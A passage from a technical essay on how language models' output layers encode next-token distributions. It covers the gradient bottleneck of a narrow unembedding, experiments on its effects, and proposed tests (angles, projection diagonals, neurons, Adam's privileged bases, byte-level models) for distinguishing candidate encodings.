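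The example from the start, with four tokens and h = (2, 1), shows the effect. Suppose the next token is "coffee", although the model gave "tea" a probability of 71.8%. The table gives the changes in the logits for a learning rate of 1. The first column of numbers is the change that would reduce the loss fastest, and the other two are the changes from updating only h or only W.

| Token | Ideal change | From updating h | From updating W |
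|---|---|---|---|
| tea | −0.72 | −0.68 | −3.59 |
| coffee | +0.74 | +0.02 | +3.68 |
| the | −0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| runs | −0.01 | +0.70 | −0.07 |

Updating h lowers the logit for "tea" but barely raises the one for "coffee", and it also raises the logit for "runs", which had nothing to do with the error. With only two dimensions, h cannot move the logits in the ideal direction.

In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi call this a gradient bottleneck and show that it also affects whole sets of contexts. Changes to H and W each alter the logit matrix by a matrix of rank at most d, so one training step can alter it by a matrix of rank at most 2d. The gradient usually has a much higher rank. Suppose that many contexts each have a single observed continuation, as "down-to-" has "earth", and that all these continuations differ. Each context's row of the gradient is negative for the observed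 token and positive for every other token. As long as at least one token in the vocabulary is not among the continuations, the negative entry in each row is larger in magnitude than the sum of the other entries in the observed tokens' columns, so the rows are linearly independent. If the continuations include all V tokens, the rank is V − 1.

Mixtures of softmaxes and learned curves don't remove this limit. Any smooth function from d numbers to V logits has at most d independent directions of change at a given point, so the signal that reaches h still has only d dimensions.

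### What a loss of 95% to 99% means

*Lost in Backpropagation* measures the bottleneck by splitting the gradient into a part that Wᵀ passes on and a part that it maps to zero. The part mapped to zero was 95% to 99% as long as the whole gradient across GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, on 10,000 web documents.

The lost and surviving parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the gradient's squared length. If the lost part has 95% of the length, the surviving part has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, rather than 5%. If the lost part has 99%, the surviving part has 14%, rather than 1%. In the example above, the lost part has 84% of the length and the surviving part 54%. The paper also reports cosines of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 between the gradient and its surviving part, which agrees with this calculation because that cosine equals the surviving share of the length.

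Most of the gradient loss follows from the shape of W. A random d-dimensional subspace keeps about √(d/V) of a vector's length, which is 12% for GPT-2 small and 21% for Kimi K3. A follow-up paper, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), says that trained output layers lose about as much as random matrices of the same shape. Better-chosen directions could in principle keep much more. For Pythia 1B, fewer than 1,000 directions captured 70% of the gradient, although capturing 99.9% took up to 30,000.

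A gradient can lose most of its length without losing much useful information. If a model's probabilities were already exactly right, its gradient in each context would average zero over the possible next tokens. Every individual gradient would then be sampling noise, so W could remove 95% of its length without removing any useful information.

*Lost in Backpropagation* therefore also compares how much the loss falls when the logits move along the full gradient and when they move only in ways that a change in h can produce. For the same total change in the logits, the full gradient was orders of magnitude more effective. However, the loss was measured on the same batch of 1,024 tokens that supplied the gradient. Changing each logit directly can lower that loss by memorising those tokens, which does not improve the model's predictions on other text.

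The surviving signal also spreads between related tokens. In GPT-2, the signal for "May" in a sentence about John Wayne's birth also raised other months, as well as "Might" and "Must". The signal for "1907" raised neighbouring years and the fragment "metry". The paper treats this as dilution. For months and years, the sharing could instead help the model learn from less data, since a date in one text is some evidence that similar dates fit similar contexts, but raising "Might" where a month belongs has no such benefit.

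### Learning with a narrow output layer

*Lost in Backpropagation* uses an artificial language called SpamLang to separate what a model can learn from what it can express. Each text consists of one symbol, drawn at random and repeated to the end. A width of two is enough to express this language, since the model only has to rank one token highest. The paper reports training transformers of width 576 on 41 million tokens, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and at the largest size no learning rate in the tested range worked. In a sample, the model with 16,384 symbols repeated its starting symbol, but the one with 131,072 produced a jumble of symbols.

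The paper also reports on eight language models that differ only in the rank of W. Each has six layers, a width of 4,096, about 2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 49,152, and was trained on about 11 billion tokens. The table shows the final results for six of them. The average covers six multiple-choice tests, and lower perplexity is better.

| Rank of W | Average score | LAMBADA perplexity |
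|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0% | 407 |
| 128 | 46.3% | 73 |
| 512 | 49.2% | 43 |
| 1,024 | 50.4% | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 50.5% | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 50.8% | 37.3 |

The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after only 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training. On the tests, most of the benefit of raising the rank came before rank 1,000, close to the threshold that Godey and colleagues found for Llama-7B's retrained output layer. The loss on held-out text kept improving noticeably up to rank 4,096.

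These runs can't show that the gradient caused the difference, because a low-rank W also limits which distributions the model can express. By the earlier estimate, a random W of rank 32 could reliably single out only one or two tokens from this vocabulary.

### Does the lost part matter?

*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) separated the two effects. Some models computed their logits with a full-rank W and updated W normally, but the layers below received a gradient that was computed with a low-rank approximation of W and then scaled to the usual size. Others had a low-rank W throughout, as in the 2-billion-parameter runs. The table shows the average increase in loss from each change over five runs.

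| Model | Rank | Low-rank gradient only | Low-rank W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level, width 32 | 16 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Byte-level, width 32 | 8 | +0.08 | +0.18 |
| Byte-level, width 32 | 4 | +0.20 | +0.29 |
| 8,192 tokens, width 96 | 48 | +0.06 | +0.18 |

Reducing the rank of the gradient alone caused between a third and two thirds of the harm, so this effect accounts for only part of the difference between ranks in these models. Murugan adds that these runs removed directions that normally reach the layers, so they don't show that the layers would benefit from the directions that never reach them.

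The "lost" part of g still reaches W, because the gradient for W is the product of g and h, which keeps all V entries of g. In the four-token table, updating W changes the logits for this context by exactly five times the ideal amount. But every context uses the same W, so the update also changes the logits for other contexts with a similar h. When Murugan removed the perpendicular part of g from W's updates in the byte-level model, the loss rose by 0.63, more than from any low-rank change in the table.

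Murugan also has a simpler explanation for the failures on SpamLang. Each sequence repeats one symbol 64 times, so it gives only one independent example. With 131,072 symbols, 41 million tokens provide about 4.9 sequences per symbol, not the roughly 300 examples the token count suggests. A small linear model that had to map each symbol to another reached 100% accuracy with 128 separate examples per symbol, but 26.6% with two sequences of 64 repetitions. But a linear model can't use attention to copy, so this result does not settle why the transformers failed.

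In another test, increasing the number of outputs from 256 to 4,096 left the loss almost unchanged. But the added outputs were never correct, so a model could learn to ignore them, which is much easier than learning to use thousands of new tokens. The largest of these models had only 2.26 million parameters, nearly a thousand times fewer than those in *Lost in Backpropagation*, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to larger models.

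Murugan tried supplying the missing signal by several other routes, including fixed random matrices and extra paths into earlier layers. These should have helped if the signal were valuable, but none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. *Lost in Backpropagation* reports similar failures with three other methods, all of which slowed learning.

### A second path for the gradient

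Godey and Artzi later found that adding a second output layer does help. This layer copies a token from an earlier position in the text, and a learned gate mixes its probabilities with those from W. Because the new layer scores positions in the text, which are far fewer than the tokens in the vocabulary, it passes on much more of its own gradient, up to 85% of the gradient's length early in a text.

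Language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters learned faster with the copying layer and got better at predicting even the tokens they didn't copy. To find out why, Godey and Artzi blocked the copying layer's gradient from reaching the layers below in a model with 135 million parameters. The copying layer then improved the loss by 0.008 nats per token instead of 0.031, so about three quarters of the improvement depended on that gradient. They also trained models on single bytes, with 257 possible outputs and a width of 576. Because the width exceeds the number of outputs, W has enough dimensions to pass on the whole gradient, and the copying layer brought no improvement.

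Both results fit the bottleneck theory, but each has another possible explanation. Blocking the gradient also prevents the layers from learning features that make copying easier, which would hurt performance even if W passed on everything. Copying one byte at a time may also be less useful than copying whole tokens. Each test used a single training run.

The copying layer also solved SpamLang with every vocabulary up to 512,000 symbols, while the ordinary model reached 34% accuracy at the largest size. This result is consistent with both explanations of SpamLang, because the copying layer differs from the ordinary model in two ways. It has a wider path for the gradient, and it outputs whatever symbol is at the chosen position, so it doesn't need separate examples of each symbol.

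### Dimensions for expressing and dimensions for learning

The bottleneck gives developers a reason to build wider models, but it doesn't necessarily make a model of fixed width spread its code over more dimensions. Training reduces the current loss and doesn't reward a W that would make later learning easier. The error signal that reaches h along each singular direction of W is also scaled by that direction's singular value, which could reinforce a code that already relies on a few strong directions.

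A model can thus need more dimensions to learn a distribution than to express it, and how many more depends on the training signal. Zucchet and colleagues' models, for example, improved without extra dimensions when they learned from the true distributions. A trained model may also have dimensions that helped it learn but that it hardly needs for its final predictions.

One way to measure the difference would be to train a model with a full-rank W, replace W with a retrained version of rank r, and compare the result with a model whose W had rank r from the start. If the model with the replaced W did better, the extra dimensions would have helped it learn but would not be needed to express what it learned. Godey and colleagues' retrained output layers and the 2-billion-parameter runs each provide half of this comparison, but on different models and text.

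## How to tell which encoding a trained model uses

Training favors compact codes in some ways and wide ones in others, so we can't work out which encoding a model has learned from those pressures alone. We need hypotheses that make different predictions about the model's weights and its mistakes. Four of them cover the encodings described so far:

- One dimension per logit: the model can move each token's logit without moving any other.
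- Shared factors: h holds a modest number of meaningful quantities, such as topic or part of speech, and each token's row of W is a mixture of them.
- Near-perpendicular directions: each token has its own direction, which overlaps slightly with the others, as in a random W.
- Sparse hashes: each token has a small, arbitrary set of positions, as in Gibson's toy network.

The table gives the angles between rows after subtracting the average row from each, which shifts every logit by the same amount. As before, k is the number of likely tokens and ε is the expected number of false positives per set.

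| Hypothesis | Angles between rows of W | Wrongly promoted tokens | Side effects of raising one logit | Width used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension per logit | Just over 90° for every pair, in the symmetric case | No pattern | None | V − 1 for any k |
| Shared factors | Small between related tokens | Related in meaning | Related tokens rise too | Depends on the variety of the text |
| Near-perpendicular directions | Near 90°, with cosines spread by about 1/√d | Arbitrary, many by a little | Small random shifts in all other logits | About 2k ln V |
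| Sparse hashes | Near 90°, in discrete steps | Arbitrary, rarely but by a lot | Shifts in discrete steps | About 2.1k ln(V/ε) |

Near-perpendicular directions and sparse hashes are the hardest to tell apart. For the earlier hash code, which uses 22 of 321 positions, the cosines between rows average about zero and have a standard deviation of 0.056. Random directions in 321 dimensions give the same mean and standard deviation, so only the detailed shape of the distribution differs. Two hashes share a whole number of positions, so their cosines can only take values about 0.05 apart, and a histogram would show separate spikes. But the positive weights in Gibson's network varied in size, which would blur the spikes, so a smooth histogram wouldn't rule out hashes.

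An intervention might distinguish the encodings better. If we add a growing vote for "coffee" to the residual stream just before a hash code's trimming layer, the logit for "coffee" should rise until all the token's positions are on and then stop. Without trimming, it should keep rising until normalisation limits it.

The model's mistakes offer another test. If the model uses hashes, a given set of candidates should bring in the same extra token whatever the preceding text. If it uses shared factors, the extra token should be related to the candidates. The experimenter needs a measure of relatedness that doesn't come from W, such as human ratings, or the test would be circular. Related errors wouldn't rule out hashes, because a model might give related tokens overlapping hashes.

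### What the angles suggest so far

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, compared two ways of fitting many features into few dimensions. In weak superposition, a network represents only the most frequent features. In strong superposition, it represents all of them with overlapping vectors, whose squared cosines are about 1/d. Their toy network showed weak superposition when trained with strong weight decay, and strong superposition with little or negative decay. The four families of open language models they analysed showed strong superposition. This is evidence against the idea that language models reserve separate dimensions for the most common tokens and neglect the others.

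Some overlap is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues use a known bound, which says that among V directions in d dimensions, at least one pair has an absolute cosine of √((V − d)/(d(V − 1))) or more. For Kimi K3 this is 0.0116, or about 0.7° from perpendicular.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) measured similarities between input embeddings in dozens of models and found that most pairs are close to perpendicular. The exceptions include words related in spelling or meaning. On the output side, *Probability Signature* (2025) found that two tokens tend to have similar rows of W when similar tokens precede them in the training text. In a related case on the input side, the embeddings of "/a", "/b" and "/c" were similar to one another but not to that of "/e", which never appeared in the training data, so the similarity came from training.

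These results suggest a mixture in which related tokens share factors and other tokens have nearly perpendicular directions. The evidence for shared factors is stronger. Randomly initialized rows are already almost perpendicular, so many angles near 90° may show only that training did not change them.

### The same logits from different codes

A more basic problem with using angles is that replacing h with Mh and W with WM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves every logit unchanged but can change the angles between the rows of W.

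We can see this in the four-token example from the start, where h = (2, 1). Let M have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). Then Mh = (3, 2), and M⁻¹ has the rows (0, 1) and (1, −1).

| Token | Row of W | Row of WM⁻¹ | Logit from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| coffee | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| the | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −2 |
| runs | (0, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1 |

In the original version, "tea" and "coffee" share the first entry of h, and their rows are 45° apart. In the new version, they use separate entries and their rows are perpendicular. Raising the first entry by 1 to promote "tea" also lowers the logit for "runs" by 1, so "tea" does not have its own dimension, although someone who saw only the new version might conclude that each drink does.

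The same can be done at any size. In a model of width 7,168, we can pick any 7,168 tokens with linearly independent rows and choose M so that each gets its own entry. A pattern in a few thousand rows is therefore weak evidence, while one across all 163,840 rows of Kimi K3 would be much stronger, because M has too few free parameters to create it. If some M turned every row into a sparse list of zeros and ones, that would be good evidence of a hash code, although finding such an M could be very hard.

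Some properties don't depend on M at all. One is the matrix

P = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

which stays the same when WM⁻¹ replaces W. Its diagonal entry Pₜₜ measures how independently the model can move token t's logit. If we raise that logit by 1 and disturb the others as little as possible, the squares of the other changes add up to (1 − Pₜₜ)/Pₜₜ. A token with a dimension of its own has a value of 1. In the example, "tea" has 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4 in both versions, so neither has one.

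The diagonal entries add up to d, so their average is d/V, or about 4.4% for Kimi K3. Raising the logit of a token with this average value by 10 must shift the other logits by a root mean square of at least about 0.12. If a model reserved dimensions for common tokens, those tokens' diagonal entries would be close to 1, which anyone with the weights could check.

### Finding the axes

The final normalisation removes much of the freedom to choose M. It gives every h the same length, which rules out the M in the example, because that M maps (2, 1) and (1, −2), both of length √5, to vectors of length √13 and √2. Only rotations and reflections, with or without a uniform rescaling, keep equal lengths equal. These leave the angles between rows unchanged, so the angles in the first table are meaningful if we first fold the normalisation's learned constants into W. But every rotation is still allowed,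 so we can't use normalisation to find which axes the code uses.

Neurons can. Rotating the inputs of a layer of ReLUs would change its output, so each neuron's input weights pick out a particular direction in the stream. Gibson used the hidden neurons of the toy network this way to find its two-valued code. For a full-size model, a similar search could start with the last few feed-forward layers:

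1. Use W to compute each neuron's direct effect on every logit.
2. Check whether these effects fall into two clusters, and whether the tokens in each cluster have anything in common.
3. Check whether votes for the same tokens activate the neuron, as they do in the toy network.
4. Use the pattern to predict which extra token a new set of candidates will promote, and compare the prediction with the model's output.

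If the last step succeeded, the result would be hard to explain without hashes. Failure would be weaker evidence against them, because a model could spread the trimming over several layers. In a mixture of experts, different positions in the text also use different neurons.

The optimizer can favor certain axes too. Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. For a gradient of (2, 1), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along one axis, the first step lies along the gradient instead. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike in plain gradient descent.

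Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated why individual coordinates of the residual stream differ from random directions in trained models, which the architecture does not explain (*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2023). They tentatively attributed the difference to the Adam optimiser and confidently ruled out layer normalisation and rounding.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested the effect on attention layers, where two weight matrices affect the attention scores only through their product. Singh started pairs of transformers that differed only by a rotation inside this product, so they computed the same function. Each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent, up to rounding errors, but separated at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products differed by 56%. The output logits come from a similar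 product of h and W, but Singh didn't test that case, and h is the output of a whole network rather than a matrix of trainable weights.

The axes that the Adam optimiser favours are not necessarily the ones a model uses to encode next-token distributions. *S2D* (2026), a paper on storing models at lower precision, summarises earlier findings that Adam produces a few entries with extreme values, and that rotating the basis removes these outliers without hurting performance. Someone searching for special entries might therefore find effects of the optimiser instead of a code the model needs.

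### Claims about privileged directions

In the preprint *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) argue that the sign of each entry in the stream carries content and its size carries strength. They replaced every entry of the final vector with +1 or −1 according to its sign, then passed the result through W. Across four models, this preserved 56% to 94% of top-5 accuracy. Shuffling the signs among the entries reduced it to zero.

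This doesn't establish that the code is binary, because signs preserve much of a vector's direction in any basis. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the cosine between a vector and its signs is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Shuffled signs point in an unrelated direction, so they should fail whether or not the axes are special. A better control would rotate h at random, take the signs, and rotate back. If that preserved accuracy equally well, the original axes would have no special role. If the model used a hash code, the values themselves should also form two clusters. The signs can't show this, because taking signs makes any code binary.

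Nalagatla and colleagues also flipped the entries associated with a concept away from their usual signs while the models ran. This lowered the logits of the concept's tokens by 5 to 22 on average, while flipping random entries did nothing. The effect appeared only after they flipped about 200 to 500 entries. This shows that the pattern affects the output, but flipping that many entries could also lower the logits by removing an ordinary direction spread over all of them.

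In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) calls the row of W for the model's top token the prediction direction. Guda removes this direction from the stream, then finds the few remaining directions along which the stream varies most across a set of prompts, then the next few. On short questions with one-token answers, these two groups and the prediction direction made up fewer than 20 effective dimensions. Across 18 models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192, this number didn't grow with width.

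We can't infer much from these stable counts about how many dimensions a model needs across all text, even though they are far below the roughly 1,000 that Godey and colleagues found. The 224 questions came in 14 groups, each with a single answer, and 13 dimensions are enough to separate 14 points. On a more varied set of 96 story openings, the count before splitting into groups averaged 13.6. In a forum post about the work, Guda says that the dimensionality reflects the variety of the prompts and that the method can't show what happens in a single pass.

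Guda also found that the prediction direction lies 84° to 87° from the main axes of variation, and describes it as nearly perpendicular to them. In several thousand dimensions, a random direction is typically about 89° from any given axis, so the prediction direction seems slightly closer to the main axes than a random direction would be.

The interventions are more informative. In ten models, Guda scrambled one group of directions at every generation step, about 70% of the way through the layers. Scrambling the most variable group changed the first token for 64% of the prompts. Scrambling the next group usually left several tokens unchanged, and scrambling 12 random directions left about 23 unchanged on average. So the most variable directions matter most for the immediate output. This result doesn't favor any of the four hypotheses, because the directions that distinguish the prompts would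 matter under all of them.

### Confounds

Token frequency affects several of these tests. Cho and colleagues found that the rows of W encode average probability along a common direction. Two rare tokens can therefore have similar rows just because both are rare. Common tokens are also more likely to appear among a model's mistakes. We could reduce both effects by removing the frequency direction before measuring angles, and by comparing each wrongly promoted token with random tokens of similar frequency.

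Many models use the same matrix for input embeddings and for W (weight tying). Two rows of W might then be similar because this helps the model process the tokens as input, not predict them. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) found that shared matrices resemble the output matrices of comparable untied models more than their input embeddings, because gradients from the output dominate early in training. This reduces the confound for W, but untied models avoid it entirely. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 are untied, while Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 are tied.

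Training barely constrains the exact logits of unlikely tokens. If raising the logit for "tea" also moves thousands of these logits, the side effects may look complicated without affecting any prediction. Measurements of errors and side effects should therefore weight tokens by probability, as the KL divergence does.

### Byte-level models as a test

Ordinary models have too few dimensions to give each logit its own, so they can't be used to test whether training would produce that encoding. Byte-level models have enough, since they need only 256 outputs and a few special tokens. Google's ByT5 models, released in 2021, have public configurations with widths from 1,472 to 4,672, but they were trained to fill gaps in text instead of continuing it.

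Earlier experiments on small vocabularies did not test which encoding the models used. Yang and colleagues' character-level control suggests that the output layer had enough dimensions, but does not show how many the model used. Murugan's byte-level models were too narrow to have one dimension per logit. Godey and Artzi used byte-level models that were wide enough, but only to test the copying layer.

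A direct experiment could run as follows:

1. Train byte-level transformers on the same text with widths of 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096, using separate input and output matrices.
2. Freeze each model and train replacement output layers of rank r, for many values of r.
3. Find the smallest r that keeps the average KL divergence from the original predictions below a fixed tolerance, such as 0.01 nats.
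4. Repeat the training without weight decay.
5. Run the same procedure on artificial text whose true distributions need a known number of dimensions, such as 20 in one case and 255 in another.

The test needs step 3 because checking whether each logit can move alone would be uninformative. At a width of 256 or more, almost any W allows this, even before training. Step 3 is needed to tell whether the model's predictions need all those directions. If r levels off well below 255 in the wider models, they use a compact encoding even though they have room for a larger one; if r stays close to 255, their encoding isn't compact. A fall in r with weight decay would suggest that the penalty is partly responsible for a compact encoding.

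A model trained on English could need few dimensions simply because it needs few outputs. English mostly uses fewer than 100 of the 256 byte values, and 13 values never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. Training on text in many languages would reduce this problem, and the artificial text would show whether the method can detect a wide code.

Testing byte-level models can't show which code models with larger vocabularies would use. By the earlier formula, a hash code with an ε of 0.01 needs 254 dimensions for sets of 12 bytes, about as many as giving each logit its own dimension. Hashing therefore saves few dimensions, and it wouldn't be surprising if byte-level models didn't use it.

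We could test larger vocabularies by fixing the width at 2,048 and raising V from 256 to 32,000. If models use one dimension per logit whenever they can, r should grow with V until V reaches the width, whereas if they rely on shared factors, the trend in r should not change at that point. But as Murugan notes, changing the vocabulary also changes the length of the text in tokens, how often each token occurs and how many examples of it the model sees. Murugan's never-correct outputs would avoid these side effects, but a model could suppress all of them along one direction.

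### A compact code in a production model

Researchers have found a compact code in a deployed model, though it represents an internal quantity rather than the next-token distribution. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although its input is tokens of varying length.

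Researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each count of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150, they averaged the model's residual stream after an early layer. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A sparse dictionary, which breaks the stream into many rarely active directions called features, described the same curve with ten features. Each feature covers a range of counts, and two or three are active at a time.

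The curve is a compromise between placing all 150 counts on a straight line and giving each its own dimension. On a line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to distinguish or the largest counts would need very long vectors. Giving each count its own dimension would waste dimensions. On the curve, nearby counts have similar vectors. As the gap between two counts grows, their vectors point in partly opposite directions, then become similar again. The researchers call this pattern ringing and show that it arises when many ordered points have to fit into few dimensions.

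They also found that sine and cosine waves describe the curve almost as well as the best-fitting dimensions do, so it is related to the moment curve from the earlier constructions. In exact arithmetic, three pairs of ideal waves, which take six dimensions, could rank any three chosen points above all the others. The model's code is far less precise, since classifiers trained to recover the count were typically off by about five characters.

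Two interventions showed that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's subspace from an early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. The researchers then took a 42-character line and replaced the average vector for its character count with the one for another count. Editing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

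The choice of test mattered because a linear prediction of the count from the stream explained 98.5% of the variance, which could easily suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction. The researchers say that their first attempts with such methods went badly, and that they found the right quantities only after looking at the dictionary's features. Results from follow-up work on open models are less uniform. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks, and HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), which includes Llama 3.1 8B, disagrees with part of the original account.

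The study doesn't show how Haiku encodes its next-token distribution. The researchers compared the model's predictions with those for the same text without line breaks, to test whether it moves probability to the line break from every word too long to fit on the line. They found that it does not seem to do this.

A curve also suits counts because they have a natural order. Most of a vocabulary has no such order, but some groups of tokens do, and other researchers cited in the study have found similar curves for years and dates. The rows of W for numbers, years and months are therefore a sensible place to look for the same kind of code at the output.
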